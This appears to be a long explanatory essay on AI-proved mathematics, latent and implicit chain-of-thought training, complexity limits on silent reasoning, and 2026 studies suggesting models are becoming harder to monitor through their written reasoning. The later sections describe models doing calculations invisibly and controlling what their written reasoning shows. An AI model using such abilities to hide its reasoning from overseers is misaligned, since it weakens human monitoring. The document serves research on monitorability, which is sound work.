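Other statements need far more reading. Nobody has to read a prover's proof, even if it is millions of lines long, but someone still has to read the definitions that the statement depends on. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post says that its author had not met anyone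 who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The formal statement may also be the wrong theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

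A checked proof may also let people know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge's proof came with a four-page note and no paper. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims without fully proving any of them.

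People can also verify a human-written proof without fully understanding it. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had lingering doubts about one of his proofs and asked for a formal check. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team that verified it made only minor corrections and simplified the argument, without fully understanding it. The formal work helped people work through a difficult proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see great promise in formalization but warn that rushing to formalize everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

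### Proofs in ordinary language and bare predictions

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language. Such a proof can explain an idea well, but to check it, a reader has to fill in steps that the author left out. OpenAI had to retract three of its 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

A network that only predicts whether a statement is true gives a reader nothing to check. Its accuracy on other statements is an average, and a mathematical pattern can hold for many cases before it fails. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257. A network trained only on smaller cases would have no counterexample in its training data and would likely predict that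 the conjecture is true.

Such predictions do little harm inside a prover. One of them, Reaper-1's estimate of the remaining steps, can be badly wrong. When Wang and colleagues replaced every estimate with zero, Reaper-1 solved 193 of the 244 MiniF2F problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one step longer on average. A wrong estimate can slow the search or make it miss a proof, but it doesn't affect which proofs the kernel accepts.

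## Training a language model to skip its written steps

A language model can multiply 12 by 34 step by step, writing out the partial products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 and then adding them to get 408. A model that skips these steps outputs only 408, which is faster because each token of the partial products needs its own forward pass.

Training a model on questions and answers alone rarely works for longer multiplications. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, to multiply two five-digit numbers. The model got 2% of the products right when trained on answers alone and 100% when trained on written steps. They then looked for a way to train with the steps but answer without them, which they call implicit chain of thought.

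### Imitating a teacher's hidden states

A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. While a model writes out partial products, its hidden states contain information about them. The method of Deng and colleagues trains a second model to predict some of those hidden states from the question alone:

1. Train a teacher to write the steps and then the answer. Its hidden states for the steps form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token.
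2. Pick one hidden state from each layer, moving diagonally through the grid so that higher layers go with later tokens. Train a student to produce the answer from the question and these hidden states.
3. Train a third network, the emulator, to predict the chosen hidden states z₁, …, z_L from the question.
4. Connect the emulator to the student and train them together on the final answer.

The loss in the third stage is a squared error, summed over the L layers:

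Σ ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖²

The emulator is trained by regression, so it averages multiple solutions, as happened with the robot arm. If a question asks for the total of 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the average of the two hidden states matches neither calculation. For word problems, the researchers therefore had the emulator predict several alternatives with a probability for each, which raised accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2% in one test.

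With this method, GPT-2 Medium got 96% of the products of five-digit numbers right and answered about five times as fast as it did with written steps. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers instead of 24, got 97% right with four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit ones. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, GPT-2 Medium scored 22%, compared with 17% after training on answers alone and 44% with written steps.

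Before the fourth stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Training the two networks together raised accuracy on word problems from 9.4% to 21.9%, but the translated words no longer made sense afterwards. The loss depended only on the final answer, so training did not push the internal steps to stay readable.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

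Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this arrangement with a simpler one called stepwise internalization. A single model first learns to write all the steps. Training then deletes tokens from the beginning of the steps, a few at a time, while the model continues to learn. If x is the question, z₁, …, z_m are the tokens of the steps, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens deleted so far, the loss is

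−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, z_m | x)

When s reaches m, only −log P(y | x) remains, which is the loss for producing the answer alone. The example below shows how the text the model must produce for 12 × 34 shrinks. The digits are in reverse order so that the model works out the ones digit first, as people do on paper.

| Tokens deleted | Remaining steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
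| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

Training this way is fragile because every deletion suddenly changes the task. The standard schedule deleted 8 tokens in each pass through the training data. When the schedule deleted 16, the model never recovered. In one pair of runs that differed only in their random starting point, one model learned to multiply without the steps and the other failed.

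With this method, GPT-2 Small multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out the steps, which take 246 tokens. A version that wrote the steps scored 100% but took 11 times as long, and one trained only on the answers scored 0%. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not skip every step, but a version that kept some of them was right over 70% of the time and was four times as fast as writing them all.

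Results on GSM8K were weaker and varied between models. After stepwise internalization, Mistral 7B scored 51% without writing steps, compared with 68% when it wrote them and 38% when trained only on answers. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 31%, 74% and 28% respectively, so stepwise internalization recovered almost none of the benefit of writing steps.

### Training on the answers of slow methods

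Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model using only final answers in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. In psychology, System 1 is quick, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. The paper uses System 2 to mean any method in which a model writes intermediate text, including methods that prompt it several times.

The researchers ran a slow method several times on each question and kept the majority answer, dropping questions that had none. They then discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to give the majority answer directly. In effect, the loss is −log P(ŷ | x), where x is the question and ŷ is the majority answer. This training needs no labeled answers, but a mistake the model makes consistently will pass the filter and enter the training data.

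| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | After distillation | Tokens, slow method → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 41.5 → 25.5 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112.4 → 50.3 |
| Trivia questions with a biased opinion added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |

The distilled model did far better than its teacher at joining letters, but much of that gain came from practice at the task. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, also raised its accuracy, from 30.0% to 69.5%. On the coin task, training on direct answers gave only 54.5%, so the improvement there came from the slow method's answers.

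Yu and colleagues could not distil complex mathematical reasoning that depends on a chain of thought. They point out that humans can't do some tasks without deliberate thought either.

### Replacing words with hidden states

Other methods keep the intermediate steps but stop writing them as text. Normally, a language model uses its last hidden state to choose a word, and that word becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presented Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in which the hidden state itself becomes the next input. The model does this a fixed number of times and then returns to ordinary text for the answer. This latent chain of thought still takes several passes, but usually fewer than written reasoning.

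There is no correct hidden state to compare with, so Coconut also starts from written steps and replaces them gradually. At stage k, latent steps take the place of the first k written ones. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at that stage as

L⁽ᵏ⁾ = E[ −log P(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | hₖ, x) ]

where s₁, …, s_M are the written steps and hₖ is the latent state that replaces the first k of them. In training, the text that the model must predict also includes the answer. The loss therefore rewards hidden states that help with the rest of the solution, whether or not they encode the deleted steps.

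Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2. On GSM8K, the model scored 34.1% with Coconut, using about 8 tokens, compared with 42.9% when it wrote out its steps, using 25 tokens, and 16.5% when it gave only the answer. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories, it scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with written steps. The researchers examined the probabilities of the next category after each latent step and found that the model considered several paths at first. They liken this to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches in parallel.

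But the latent steps were not necessary for the high score on ProsQA. A version with the same gradual deletion and no latent steps scored 95.5%, and one with identical blank tokens in their place scored 96.6%, so most of the improvement there seems to come from the gradual training. The latent steps did matter on GSM8K, since those two versions scored 21.6% and 24.1%.

### CODI and SIM-CoT

Gradual deletion can cause a model to forget what it learned at earlier stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoid the stages by training one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes the steps and the answer. As the student, it takes six latent steps and then answers. The loss has three parts:

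L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two are ordinary losses for predicting text. The third compares the model's hidden states in its two roles, at a single token: the colon in "The answer is:". It averages the absolute difference over all M layers:

L_KD = (1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

Training adjusts only the student's side of this difference. The teacher's hidden states at the colon reflect everything it has written, so matching them pushes the student to get the same information from its latent steps. Without this loss term, the student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. The researchers also had to remove the last written step from the training data, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. Keeping that step reduced the student's accuracy to 31.7%.

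GPT-2 trained with CODI scored within half a percentage point of the 44.1% it achieved with written steps. With CODI, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% with written steps, and took 0.27 seconds per problem instead of 0.73. Its training took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. By the break-even formula, saving 0.46 seconds per problem makes up for the training time after about 376,000 problems, or fewer if one subtracts the training that a model with written steps would need anyway.

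In CODI, nothing specifies what each latent step should contain. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that this can make training collapse. When they gave Coconut five latent steps, its accuracy fell to 12.5%. The hidden states had become nearly identical, and they mostly encoded numbers and had lost the operations, such as plus and minus. SIM-CoT adds a second network, a decoder, that has to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent state. If y_{k,t} is token t of step k and z_k is the latent state, the added loss is

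L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log P(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,1}, …, y_{k,t−1})

The decoder is needed only during training, so it does not slow the model down later.

### Accuracy with and without the text

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares these methods on a single base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using mathematics problems from GSM8K and commonsense questions.

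| Training | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Latent steps, SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Latent steps, CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Bare answers | 25.5% | 68.3% |

In mathematics, latent steps kept more than four-fifths of the improvement that written steps gave. On commonsense questions, written steps gave no improvement, and the model did best with no steps at all. The written steps for those questions were facts that supported the right answer, and the model may not need to work through such facts to choose it.

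Larger models have gained less from these methods. The next table shows Wei and colleagues' GSM8K results with their best latent method for each model.

| Model | Bare answers | Latent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 28.8% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 38.3% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 39.5% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

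Latent steps were slightly more accurate than written ones for GPT-2 but 7.6 points less accurate for the 8-billion-parameter model, although they used about a quarter as many tokens. The larger model averaged 65.2% with latent steps and 62.6% with written ones on three other sets of arithmetic problems. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the written steps in the training data were short equations, not the long reasoning that leading models produce. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues still described latent methods as less accurate than written reasoning.

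Longer written steps are harder to remove. When Shen and colleagues applied stepwise internalization to GPT-2, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 30.1% with solutions written as equations to 3.2% with solutions written in full sentences. Training on answers alone gave 19.1%. CODI scored 35.3% with the full-sentence solutions. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, stepwise internalization did worse than training on answers alone, even with equations (19.0% against 30.9%).

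### A procedure or a shortcut

A model that gives the right answer without writing any steps may have done the same calculation internally, or it may have learned a pattern that gives the right answer on familiar problems.

GPT-2 Small can't have memorized the answers to nine-digit multiplication problems. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues trained it on 808,000 examples, about one in a trillion of those pairs. Its 99% accuracy on new examples must come from a general method. The model has 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in the written solution, so it can't do one step per layer. It probably does many of them in parallel.

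Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results directly, using short chains of equations such as this one:

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1

The models had to give the value of A immediately. Yu compared a Mistral 7B model trained with stepwise internalization on GSM8K with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training and was told to answer directly. For each layer, Yu trained probes to predict the values of the letters from the hidden state of the last token before the answer.

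In the trained model, probes found the intermediate values in successive layers, each starting to appear once the one before it was established, which looks like a step-by-step calculation. On longer chains, the model ran out of layers before it reached the end. In the prompted model, the probes found the first value and the final answer but almost none of the values in between, and Yu suspects that this model was guessing from experience.

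That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probes examined only the last token, and Qwen could have computed D while processing the second equation and stored the value there. The two models also differ in size, so training is not the only possible reason for the contrast.

Yu then reversed the order of the equations or divided every number by 10, which changed the form of the problems but not the calculation.

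| Model | Equations | Original | Reversed | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained to skip steps | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to skip steps | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, told to skip steps | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, told to skip steps | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

The answers to the original problems were whole numbers from 0 to 19, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time. With five equations, the trained model did no better than guessing. Reversing the order alone broke its calculation on shorter chains too, and the probes no longer found any intermediate values. Qwen models that wrote out their steps, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, got nearly every problem right in every format.

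The trained model had therefore learned a real procedure, but one that worked only for short problems in a familiar layout. It may have struggled partly because it was trained on word problems, which look different from lists of equations. Qwen's drop in accuracy on reversed chains also fits the idea that it calculates as it reads, since in reverse order it can't work out any value until the last line.

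Latent steps can also hold intermediate results. When Shen and colleagues converted CODI's hidden states into their five most likely words, the expected intermediate results were among them in 97.1% of problems with one such result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. The hidden states contain more than those words, though. GPT-2 models trained to write out just the decoded results, or those results and the operations, scored 34.0% to 35.7% on GSM8K, compared with CODI's 43.7%. Latent steps may contribute very little on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues cite two studies in which removing the steps when the model answered did not reduce accuracy.

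Written steps don't guarantee a robust procedure. On a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fell to 16.5% with written steps and 16.3% with latent ones. The network still does the arithmetic for each written equation internally.

### What a checker loses

Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 34 and writes 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 350 and 48 + 350 = 398. A person can check each equation with a calculator, find that the second is wrong, correct it and redo the addition. If the model outputs only 398, the person can recompute 12 × 34 and learn that the answer is wrong, but not which part of the model's calculation failed.

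Some tests of an arithmetic answer take less work than recomputing it. One is to replace each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until a single digit is left. For 12 × 34, 12 becomes 3, 34 becomes 7, and the product of 3 and 7, 21, becomes 3. The correct answer must also become 3, so 398, which becomes 2, must be wrong. The test misses some errors, such as 480, which also becomes 3. A program checker could instead ask the model for 12 × 30 and 12 × 4 and compare their sum with its first answer. If the results disagree, at least one of the three answers is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show how the model arrived at the first one.

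Word problems rarely have such tests. In one GSM8K problem, John writes 20 pages a day, and the solver has to find how long he will take to write three books of 400 pages each. The correct steps are 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60. If a model writes 400 / 20 = 20, the arithmetic is right, but a reader can see that it has counted only one book. To check an answer of 20 given without steps, the reader has to work out the total number of pages, which is half of the solution.

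Decoding the latent steps could restore some of this information, but the match rates for CODI come only from problems it answered correctly, and a checker needs the steps most when the answer is wrong. Deng and colleagues suggest training a model to work both with and without written steps, so users can choose between speed and readability. If such a model gave only an answer first and wrote out a solution later, the solution would come from a second calculation and might not show an error made in the first.

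## How much reasoning fits without writing it down

Deng and colleagues had to remove the written steps a few at a time during training before GPT-2 could multiply without them. Larger models can solve some problems in one pass without this training. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows that there are limits to what a transformer can work out before it writes anything. Tests published in 2026 estimate how much leading models actually work out without writing.

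### A list of swaps

Five cards, A to E, lie in a row. Someone calls out pairs of positions, and the cards in those positions change places.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 3 | C A B D E |
| 3 and 5 | C A E D B |
| 1 and 2 | A C E D B |

A language model can write out these lines one by one. Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so no line gets harder to write as the list of swaps gets longer. A model that has to answer immediately must compute the final order in a single forward pass.

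During that pass, a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, but each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. A 32-layer transformer therefore does at most 32 rounds of calculation in sequence. If it applied one swap per layer, it could apply only 32 swaps.

Combining the swaps takes fewer rounds. Together, the first two swaps in the table put the third card first, the first card second and the second card third. The network can combine the last two swaps into a single rearrangement at the same time. Joining the two rearrangements then gives the final order, so four swaps take two rounds. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. With this method, n swaps take about log₂ n rounds. That number grows slowly but without limit, so a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide. Nobody has found a method that needs only a fixed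 number of rounds, or proved that none exists.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

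TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- Gates can have any number of inputs, and they include MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. TC⁰ circuits can do a huge amount of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. The result about transformers assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

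Tracking five cards is probably outside TC⁰, although TC⁰ circuits can track four or fewer. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five cards is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that are not in TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cards through swap lists of every length without writing down intermediate steps.

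Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found a tighter limit under a stricter assumption about arithmetic. A network that rounds every intermediate sum to a fixed number of digits can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates. It cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This limit doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. For some other number formats, Li and colleagues left open whether the TC⁰ limit holds when the network rounds at every step.

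### What written steps add

Writing removes the limit on sequential steps. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes about T tokens first. In symbols,

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n)]

where n is the length of the input, SIZE[T(n)] is the class of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve, and CoT[T(n)] is the class that transformers can solve with about T(n) written steps. T(n) may grow as any fixed power of n.

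In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Take a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁":

1. The transformer looks up x₁, reverses it and writes the result.
2. It looks up x₂ and the token it has just written, applies AND and writes the answer.

If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the network writes 1, then another 1. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so all the layers are available again for the next gate. In the proof, the numbers that mark each token's position store the circuit's wiring, and the network can be different for each input length.

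Each swap in the card problem needs only a small circuit, since five cards have just 120 possible orders. The circuit for n swaps therefore grows in proportion to n, and about n written steps are enough.

Written tokens help a model reason only if they contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been. The dots gave the model more forward passes but no results to build on, and it did no better than when it answered directly.

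The number of steps matters too. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, including the card problem |
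| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n |

The last two rows assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which one position draws on others) and a slightly more general version of the usual rescaling of numbers between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer that many times would probably be impractical.

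A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a circuit can try every possible text in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 different texts.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects and name the object in one position. Without written steps, the models were usually right about 20% of the time, the rate for random guessing among five objects. With written steps, they learned the task even with few layers. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate results without being able to build on them. Models trained this way did worse than the ones that wrote steps. Shallow models trained this way did well on sequences of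 moderate length when the task was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which a fixed-depth circuit can do.

### Repeating layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. This lets it do more sequential computation without adding weights or writing more text. The repetition happens within each token's forward pass, whereas Coconut adds latent steps between the question and the answer.

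Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a looped transformer can track the cards if its number of repeats grows as log n, as the method of combining swaps in pairs would suggest. The same number of repeats lets it decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. If the usual conjectures are true, a transformer that isn't looped would need to write more than a logarithmic number of tokens for either problem. Making the network wider instead would require its width to grow faster than any fixed power of n. For these problems, repeating layers requires the least growth of the three options, and it leaves no text to check.

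The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a failure called latent overthinking, in which later repeats overwrite correct intermediate results and can undo a finished solution. The paper fixes this by adding a connection between repeats that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With this connection, a network of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and continued to improve beyond 20,000 effective steps, none of which were written down.

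### From worst cases to everyday tasks

The TC⁰ limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, but real problems are limited in length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could track the cards through up to 107 swaps, and one with 80 layers through about 440,000. Some setting of the weights could handle these lengths, but a trained model may fail much earlier. Even so, the theory doesn't prevent large models from doing most serial tasks of everyday size without writing down the steps.

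Many tasks that people do step by step are not serial in this sense. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out multiplying numbers of any length without written steps. This is consistent with GPT-2 Small's success at multiplying nine-digit numbers after stepwise internalization.

The theory also counts a problem as solved only if the answer is right for every input. A model that tracks swaps correctly 99% of the time fails this standard but may be good enough for many uses. A problem can also be in TC⁰ without a particular model having learned to solve it. The proofs therefore can't show how much a given model can do without writing down its steps, and researchers have to measure it.

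### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Evaluators often express it as the time a person would need for the same problem. They collect problems with known or estimated human times, make the model answer immediately, and find out how its success rate falls as the times get longer. One way to summarize the results is to fit a curve such as

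P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the probability that the model solves a problem that takes a person t minutes, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon h is the human time at which the model solves half of the problems. For a model with h = 10 and β = 1, the curve gives 83% for two-minute problems, 50% for ten-minute problems and 14% for hour-long ones. The model itself may answer all of them in seconds.

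The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organization that tests leading models before their release. In December 2026 it published the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) and a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the start of September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competitor in school mathematics contests about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

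Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and such estimates can be far off. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes for AI agents, which are allowed to write out their reasoning. Changing how the analysis handled human times moved the estimated growth rate by less than 10%. But if all the human times were too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, Astra's figure could be as low as 17 minutes or as high as 92. The figure for earlier models would shift the same way, though, so Astra's would still be almost seven times as high.

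The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor guide to the number of steps in the calculation. A contestant may spend 35 minutes looking for the right idea and five minutes carrying it out. A model might recognize the idea at once because it has learned from many similar problems, or consider several ideas in parallel, and then need only a short calculation in sequence. A person tracking cards, by contrast, needs no ideas but has to go through every swap. At two seconds per swap, a person could go through 1,200 swaps in 40 minutes, but Astra's result doesn't show that it could track that many silently.

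### Perplexity and silent reasoning

The ability to answer without writing seems to grow with the quality of a model's pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure the quality of the predictions by their perplexity. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

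*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, November 2026) examines how a model's development affects the usefulness of its written reasoning to a monitor. It studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models each affect two proxies for monitorability: capability without chain of thought (no-CoT capability), and how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. No-CoT capability matters because a model has to write something down only when a task is too hard for it to do silently.

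Pachocki and colleagues found that silent reasoning improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining but before any further training. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase the model's control over its written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

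One plausible reason for the link with perplexity is that people leave out steps when they write. A web page might contain "12 × 34 = 408" without the partial products, or a problem followed directly by its answer. To give "408" a high probability, a model has to do the multiplication before it reaches that point in the text. Learning to predict such passages trains the model to answer without written steps, so ordinary pretraining would teach some of what Deng and colleagues deliberately taught GPT-2.

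The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) reanalysed the relationship between the perplexity of base models and the silent reasoning of the finished models built on them, and found a strong correlation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published perplexity scores for their pretrained models. Draganover calls on all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

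The details of the reanalysis come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary on a satirical site written by an AI. It estimates the no-CoT horizon of an internal OpenAI model at 25 minutes (error bars 15 to 50 minutes). The trend is a straight line on the post's plot, which implies that the horizon is growing exponentially, and it would reach an hour in 2027 if it continued. That date is uncertain because an hour is about 1.3 doublings from 25 minutes, but two from 15 minutes and only about a quarter of a doubling from 50.

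The post also tested the relationship on 25 models whose weights anyone can download. It estimated their perplexity on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Models that run only on a company's servers are harder to study, because outsiders can't always switch off their written reasoning. The analysis left out any Claude model that reasoned in writing on more than 10% of the problems. For the remaining models, it marked every answer with written reasoning as wrong, so their ability to solve the problems without it may be somewhat higher than measured.

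A correlation across models can't show that lower perplexity is the cause. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and larger models usually have more layers, which alone allows more sequential calculation. Which of these is the cause may not matter much to a developer, since making models larger is one of the usual ways to lower perplexity.

### GPT-6 Astra and the reported loops

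Perplexity doesn't seem to explain Astra's results fully. Astra appeared to lie on the trend in OpenAI's analysis, which included Astra in the data used to fit that trend. Including an unusual model shifts the fitted line towards it. When the reanalysis fitted the line only to models that came before Astra, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. A standard deviation here measures how far models typically lie from the line. The comparison includes too few models to convert these figures into reliable probabilities, but both models clearly did much better than the earlier trend predicted.

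A looped architecture could explain the difference. Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that this would make some or all of its reasoning invisible. The report added to a dispute over the release, in which safety researchers pointed out that the model seemed to reason less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

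Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that current leading models, including Astra, have a computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply appears in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an essay about Astra. If he is right, Astra is not running its layers hundreds of times for each token. But a factor of two could still matter for serial problems. In Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation, going from 32 layers to 80, a factor of 2.5, made the longest manageable list of swaps about 4,000 times as long.

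*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats Astra's looping as a rumour. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that it would explain Astra's shorter chains of thought. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less text. Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

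This argument explains why a model might write less when it is free to write. AISI instead measured what a model can solve without writing any working. Fewer mistakes would help there too, but the model also has to fit the whole calculation into its forward passes. Looping would make that easier, and OpenAI's own study found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. However, the training data could also have contributed. Outsiders would need a looped and an ordinary version of the same model, trained on the same data, to separate these effects.

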